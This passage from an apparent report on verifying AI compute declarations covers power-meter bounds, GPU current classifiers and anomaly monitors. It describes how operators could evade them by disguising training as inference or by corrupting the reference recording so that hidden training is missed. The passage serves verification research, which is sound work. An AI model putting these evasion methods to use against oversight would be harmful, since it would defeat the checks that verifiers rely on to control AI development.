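| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two language-model workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
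| The chip's background power was that of a GPU in use | 0.059 |

No verifier can yet read the clock speed of an untrusted chip reliably. Without a reliable reading, re-running the declared work leaves the bound near 1. All these figures also depend on the declared work having taken place, which a power meter can't confirm. The researchers took their readings from the chip's energy counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. An external meter would add its own errors.

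A power meter is more useful for checking a claim that a chip was idle. With no declared work, *h* is zero and only the uncertainty in background power remains. The formula then gives a β of 0.26, or about 0.05 if hidden work uses as much energy as the measured language-model workloads. For the 120,000 missing chip-hours in the account, these shares would allow between 0.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> hidden operations, compared with 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> without a meter. This assumes that measurements of one GPU hold for 1,000, which nobody has tested.

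### Can the current reveal what kind of work ran?

A measurement of total energy leaves out how the current varied over time, which may show what the chip was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this in September 2026 by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data.

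Training was recognisable mainly by a dip in power draw when the program updated the weights. This pattern is slow enough for cheap sensors to detect. The results barely changed when the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four tests. For the most difficult disguise, detection ranged from 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need more chip-hours, which would widen the gap in the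 account.

The high accuracy may not carry over to other recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two versions of this classifier to new recordings from an H200. One version labelled all of the declared prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but missed one hidden training run. The two studies used different sampling rates and workloads, so this isn't a fair test of the method's potential, but it does show that a verifier can't assume a classifier trained elsewhere will work on the operator's chips.

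### Comparing the current with the declaration

In Kimpson's method, published in November 2026, the verifier records the GPU's current during declared work and later looks for readings that don't match. The method needs no examples of training, and it suits the search for omitted work because an alarm means the chip did something undeclared.

The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. One set of recordings was used to train the monitor to score how unusual each five-second window was compared with this work. A separate set determined the score above which the monitor flagged a window. It raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

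The software flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted 188 usable episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected them all, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are excellent, but the test was small. The GPU ran a single model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. The operator didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor, and the study left out the type of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with. The GPU ran inference for less than half an hour of the false-alarm test and was idle for the rest. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour. Even if each GPU produced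 only one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 a day.

An alarm also doesn't prove a violation. The monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared non-AI work as to hidden training, and its scores couldn't distinguish the two. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but may have an innocent cause.

### Who controls the reference recording?

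The verifier has to record the reference on the operator's GPU, and the operator's host decides what that GPU runs during the recording. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt.

| Reference recording | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and honest | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only text generation recorded | Flagged, but the alarm was usually already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
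| Idle time used to set the threshold but missing from the examples | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training secretly included | Can be missed | No additional alarms |

A verifier would quickly notice a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the GPU is idle, but could easily overlook one that misses hidden training, because a working monitor would also stay quiet if the operator were honest.

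A verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the fault in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, but it might not expose a corrupt reference. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed one hidden run entirely. A verifier who ran the test would have wrongly concluded that the monitor worked. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

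The verifier also needs to make the recordings on several days. A short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. More sessions make the reference more reliable but give a dishonest operator more opportunities to corrupt it.

Kimpson concludes that a verifier must witness the reference recordings under conditions in which the operator can't train. An inspector beside the server can guard the probe but can't see which kernels the GPU is running. The verifier could supply the software for the session and use attestation to confirm that nothing else had loaded, but the reference would then depend on the same signing keys and software reviews as a workload certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the expected signals on the verifier's own hardware instead, so that the recording doesn't involve the operator's host. But the signals would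 have to match those from the operator's chips, and a manufacturer allied with the prover could have sabotaged the verifier's chips too.

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem when they check a nuclear warhead by comparing it with a template. As Kimpson notes, the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. A warhead's design seldom changes, but an AI company regularly introduces new models and software. Every declared workload has to be in the reference, so the verifier would have to keep returning to make new recordings on machines that the operator controls. Kimpson didn't test how the reference would grow as more workloads were declared.
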